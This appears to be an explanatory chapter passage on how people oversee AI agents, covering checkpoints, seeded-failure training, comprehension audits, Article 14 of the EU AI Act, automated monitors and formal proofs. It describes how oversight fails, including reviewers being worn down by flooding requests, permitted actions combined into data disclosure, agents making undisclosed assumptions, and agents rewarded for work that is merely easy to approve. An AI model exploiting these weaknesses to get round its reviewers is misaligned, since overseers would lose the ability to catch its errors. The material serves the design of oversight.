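Reviewing cases by hand slows routine work. The researcher in the hospital study would need two hours to review all 60 suspiciously long stays herself, at two minutes each. Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a more basic objection in 2002, arguing that automation changes the job it enters, so a designer cannot hand one step to a machine and expect the person's other steps to stay the same. The researcher reviewing the 60 stays has a new task, judging a list that a program drew up, and she never sees the implausible stays it failed to flag.

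### Displays people will read

Better displays are meant to reduce misunderstanding and surprise, but the results from aviation and nuclear control rooms are mixed. Agents add a difficulty because their reasoning is usually shown as a great deal of text. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped this text or gave up on it because there was too much. One felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

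A better layout can at least save time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of the steps taken by an agent that operates a computer, and people found errors faster with it. This helps overloaded reviewers, but they won't necessarily find more errors.

Passi and Singh recommend showing only cues that suit the task and the user. For the hospital merge, these might be the number of patients from each hospital, the number expected, and a note about one of the program's limits, that it compares patient numbers character by character. A researcher who knew the hospitals might think of the leading zeros when she read the note. However, someone has to work out in advance which facts will matter. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can make people trust a system more than they should.

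A display can also help supervisors notice when actions that look harmless individually could cause harm together. An agent might have permission to read patient records and to send files to a collaborator, but doing one after the other could disclose private data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that link each request to the agent's earlier actions and show their combined consequence.

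### Fewer approvals, in better places

Asking for approval less often should reduce the fatigue and habit that make people click through prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that sending too many decisions to a tiring person can make a system less safe. Sending too many also leaves the system open to flooding, in which an attacker wears the reviewer out with requests before making the one they want approved.

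Plan approval is a good way to prevent trouble, but it leaves catching trouble during the run about as hard as before. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised through a plan. Once a problematic action was visible, however, the plan-based arrangements did not improve people's success at stopping it by nearly as much. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

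*When Should Users Check?* presents a model that places checkpoints in an agent's run to minimize the expected total time. At each checkpoint, the user checks the work so far. If something is wrong, the user finds and corrects the first bad step, and the agent redoes everything after it. Adding checkpoints increases the time spent checking but reduces the work to redo.

Suppose the hospital analysis has 12 ten-minute steps, each with a 5% chance of going wrong. The chance of a fault in the first four steps is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Finding it after step four instead of at the end avoids running eight steps on bad data, which saves 80 minutes. A checkpoint there saves about 15 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes five minutes. A five-minute checkpoint after step 11 is more likely to find a fault (43%), but it isn't worthwhile because it can save only the last ten minutes,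 or about four minutes on average. If each step had only a 1% chance of going wrong, the checkpoint after step four would save about three minutes on average and wouldn't be worthwhile either.

In one experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints placed by a model cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. Tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, 2% less when it came in the middle and 4.5% more when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

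These savings would probably be smaller with a reliable agent, because six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, and a checkpoint only adds time when a run has no error. In the model, a person who checks will find the fault, but people often look at a silent error and miss it. An overnight run that stops for approval will also sit idle until someone is awake to approve it.

Liu and colleagues use the arrangement that takes the least of the researcher's attention, a single approval for each campaign. The software checks that the instrument can run the proposed method before it requests approval, so the researcher doesn't review plans that could never work. The approval screen also shows the goal in the agent's own words, so she can catch a misunderstanding before the first measurement. If she refuses, the plan stays a draft and the agent can revise it.

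### Training with seeded failures

People who have only seen a machine succeed tend to check it too little. Warning them that it can fail has little effect, but letting them experience a failure can work much better. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this on 24 engineering students in the same kind of spacecraft simulation. An aid raised an alarm when something broke and offered a diagnosis. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

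In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to catch the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the trained group failed to catch it in time. The warned group had learned nearly the same lesson from the first miss, so the training mainly helped people learn it before a miss that mattered.

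The extra effort was modest. The trained students looked up information about 19 times a minute during quiet periods, compared with 14 for the others, and an hour of training was long enough to include the missed faults.

What the students learned did not carry over to other kinds of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Conversely, people in an earlier study who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. A laboratory that trains its staff on crashed jobs should therefore not expect them to become better at spotting a missing hospital unless it deliberately introduces that fault in training too.

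*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger test with 88 students. The aid gave half of them one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the last one | Followed the last, wrong diagnosis: no earlier failure | Followed it: one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
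| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Nearly all of the large overall difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, about two hours of work, the groups differed by only one person. The students who had seen a failure checked more throughout, opening 97% of the relevant readings compared with 92% in the other group, without taking significantly longer. The benefit may last, but there were too few errors to tell.

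More checking would not have helped everyone. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, and most of the five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. This helps reconcile these studies with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey also co-wrote, which concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. Seeded failures can make the bias less common without removing it.

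### Planted tests during real work

X-ray machines at airport checkpoints test screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags, then showing afterwards that the weapon was a test. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar test for people who review agents' work. An organisation would plant known errors in an agent's output, and a reviewer who missed them would take a break, move to other work or retrain.

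Planted test faults address the rarity of real ones, because people raise alarms on weaker evidence when they expect more faults. When 1% of steps are faulty and misses and false alarms count equally, an ideal watcher with a d′ of 2 catches about 10% of faults. Adding 100 planted faults to every 1,000 real steps raises the share of faulty steps to 10%. If the watcher treats every fault as real, β, the threshold for raising an alarm, falls from 99 to 9. The watcher then catches 46% of faults, or between four and five of the ten real ones instead of one. False alarms rise from about 0.5 to 18 per 1,000 normal steps.

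Real people may gain less, since most attempts to reduce the effect of rarity have had little success. Rarity also affects each type of target separately, so planted faults have to resemble the real ones. This is hard for silent errors, because a laboratory can only plant the kinds it has thought of. The laboratory must also remove every planted error afterwards, or those errors will corrupt its data.

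People who use AI also report becoming more alert after noticing a real mistake. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". The same researchers' programming experiment suggests that this alertness may fade after a single correct task, in which case a laboratory would need to plant tests often.

### Judging before the machine answers

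Once people have seen a machine's answer, it tends to influence how they judge other evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people write down their own view first, which also leaves a record that others can examine. A milder version lets users decide whether and when to see the machine's answer. Another interrupts them at important moments with a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

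Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Some designs made people either decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask for the suggestion, or wait for it. People using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received a suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave those designs out.

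The method suits research, where people often have expectations they could write down. Before opening the morning's results, the researcher could note that she expects nearly 4,000 patients, five hospitals and an average stay of around five days. This takes a few minutes, and a table with 2,900 patients would contradict her note. However, the method only helps her check the quantities she thinks to predict. It might also lead her to distrust a surprising but correct result, and to look for faults only when a result differs from her prediction.

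### Practice, rest and rotation

Scheduled manual practice is meant to slow the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues want people who oversee agents to do the underlying task regularly without AI. The evidence is indirect. Unused skills fade, and the airline pilots who rarely navigated without a computer did it badly. Nobody has established how often a data analyst would need to practise.

Doing a two-day manual analysis every three months takes eight working days a year. Some of that time is still useful because the manual analysis independently checks the automated one. But routine practice may preserve the wrong skill, since the pilots struggled more with navigation and diagnosis than with hand flying. A researcher would probably learn more from an afternoon with a deliberately damaged dataset than from repeating a clean merge.

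Breaks and rotation address fatigue. There is good evidence for breaks, since half an hour of rest reduced or removed the decline in detection in Mackworth's experiments. Rotation takes extra time because each new person has to learn the state of the process. If staff rotate every two hours and each needs 20 minutes to catch up, they spend a sixth of their time catching up. That may be worthwhile in an automated laboratory, where a sign can disappear before anyone notices it. Rotation makes less sense for someone reading a finished log, who can stop and return to it later.

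Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if people stop asking questions as the stakes rise, they may be paying less attention. Dissanayake and colleagues found that heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish tasks in which people caught a silent error from those in which they missed it. Eye movements were also unreliable. Time spent on the task was a better guide, but reviewers who know they are being timed can inflate it by leaving a window open, and an employer could use the same records to judge their productivity.

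Other proposals would change the supervisor's job. Mitchell and colleagues would remove targets that reward output alone and bar people from reviewing work if they benefit from its approval. Passi and Singh want organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. In research, these requirements can conflict, because the person who knows the data best is often an author who wants to publish.

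Mitchell and colleagues give no effect sizes for their proposals and recommend using several together. Breaks, planted tests and outside audits still work when a reviewer's judgement is poor, which is an advantage over prompts that ask the reviewer to think harder. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may train new systems on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, that training could reward agents for producing work that is easy to approve.

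### Comprehension audits

The remedies so far try to help people understand a machine's work. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether they do. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses and studies a piece of research, then questions the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those questioned may use software to find and show their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

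The team must explain in depth how it designed the work, how the code behaves and why it made its main decisions. It must also know the findings well, but it doesn't have to explain neural network behavior that the whole field doesn't understand. Each important aspect of the work needs at least one team member who can answer questions about it. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands. Repeated failures would suspend a unit's right to release anything.

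This is a proposal for leading AI companies, and none has tried it. The argument for it is based on falling rates of human review comments and on experiments in which accountability sometimes made people check more.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If staff fail to understand a share f of their projects, the chance that n random audits find at least one such project is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
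|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures hold only if an audit always recognises a lack of understanding. If auditors recognised it only half the time, a company where 10% of projects should fail would need 45 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Random sampling is also better at detecting a general decline than a single dangerous project. In a company with 1,000 projects, 22 random audits would have about a 2% chance of including any given project, although auditors could deliberately choose the riskiest ones.

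Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time (roughly seven per audit). This leaves out the auditors' initial training, the work of giving them access, and the time staff would need to understand work they now approve without reading closely, which would probably be the largest addition. The scheme is meant to make staff spend that time, but this would reduce some of the speed for which companies adopted agents. Because the pilot would not stop any work, it could measure how much time audits take and whether auditors agree with one another, but not how a company behaves when an audit blocks a release.

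Auditors with enough expertise are scarce, and those a company pays or admits voluntarily have a reason to be lenient. Staff might cram for the audit, so the auditors would prepare without telling them and give little notice of the meeting. A team can also understand its work and still be wrong. The rubric does not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding, so a researcher who could explain every line of the merge might pass while wrongly believing that all five hospitals write patient numbers in the same way. A good auditor would ask how she knew that the formats matched.

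### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

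High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems built and put into use solely for scientific research. An agent that estimates a drug's effect for a paper would normally fall outside Article 14, but a system that used the estimate to choose patients' treatment could fall within it.

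These duties do not yet apply as of late 2026. EU lawmakers postponed the dates set in the Act from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names the right problems, including automation bias, but being aware of a bias does little to prevent it. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the Act doesn't specify how much an overseer must understand. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize such rules for describing what overseers should be able to do without addressing whether anyone could do it at each decision. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. The separation matters because Skitka's pairs of students, who worked together, caught no more of the aid's errors than students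 working alone.

### Automated screening

A program that checks an agent's actions doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands. Screening takes computing time and wrongly blocks some actions, and it does little to catch mistaken analyses.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gives automated monitors a task closer to research. A monitor has to find important choices that an agent made without telling its user, such as an assumption it used to fill a gap in the instructions, and point to the evidence in the record. In the hospital study, a useful monitor would report that the agent had treated patient numbers 0417 and 417 as different people and show where. The researcher could then check that one issue instead of reading a long log. But a monitor built on a similar language model might make the same assumption and fail to report it.

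### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proof more completely removes the need for supervisors to watch. A person or machine writes every step of the proof in a language with exact rules, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If the program accepts it, the conclusion follows, even if an AI took many wrong turns to find the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities. At five seconds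 a line, a person working full time would need about 12 years to read it. The communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks.

After a computer check of this kind, people still have to confirm that the proof is of the right statement. In ordinary notation, the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. A reader has to confirm that the formal version has the same conditions, that its ζ is the function mathematicians mean, and that the proof adds no assumptions. Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, for example, so a familiar formula may not mean quite what a mathematician expects. But many experts can check these things independently, since they only have to read a short statement and its definitions rather than 17 million lines.

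The same approach could cover parts of a data pipeline, with the same risk of proving the wrong thing. Suppose a programmer proves that every patient in the merged table comes from the original files. A program that returns an empty table satisfies this. A stronger statement might be that every patient number in both of the merged lists also appears in the result. But if the statement treats 0417 and 417 as different numbers, the faulty merge satisfies it too, and the proof is correct even though 1,100 patients are missing. Only someone who knows how the hospitals write their patient numbers can see the statement's flaw.

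Most of what a data analyst needs to know has no complete formal statement. An estimate of how much a drug shortens hospital stays depends on how doctors chose which patients received it, whether the wards recorded the dates correctly and which differences between hospitals the model should allow for. A proof can show that the estimate follows from assumptions about these things, but not that the assumptions are true. A proof also cannot settle the choice between two sound methods, since the agents that measured trading volume in dollars and those that measured it in shares could all have proved their arithmetic correct.

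Simpler automatic checks provide some of the benefit with far less effort. A single rule, written in a few minutes, could stop the run unless the patients in the merged table, plus the duplicates and documented exclusions, add up to the original 4,000. It would have caught the missing hospital on the first night, before the model ran. It would not have detected a ward that recorded stays in hours, because none of those patients were missing.
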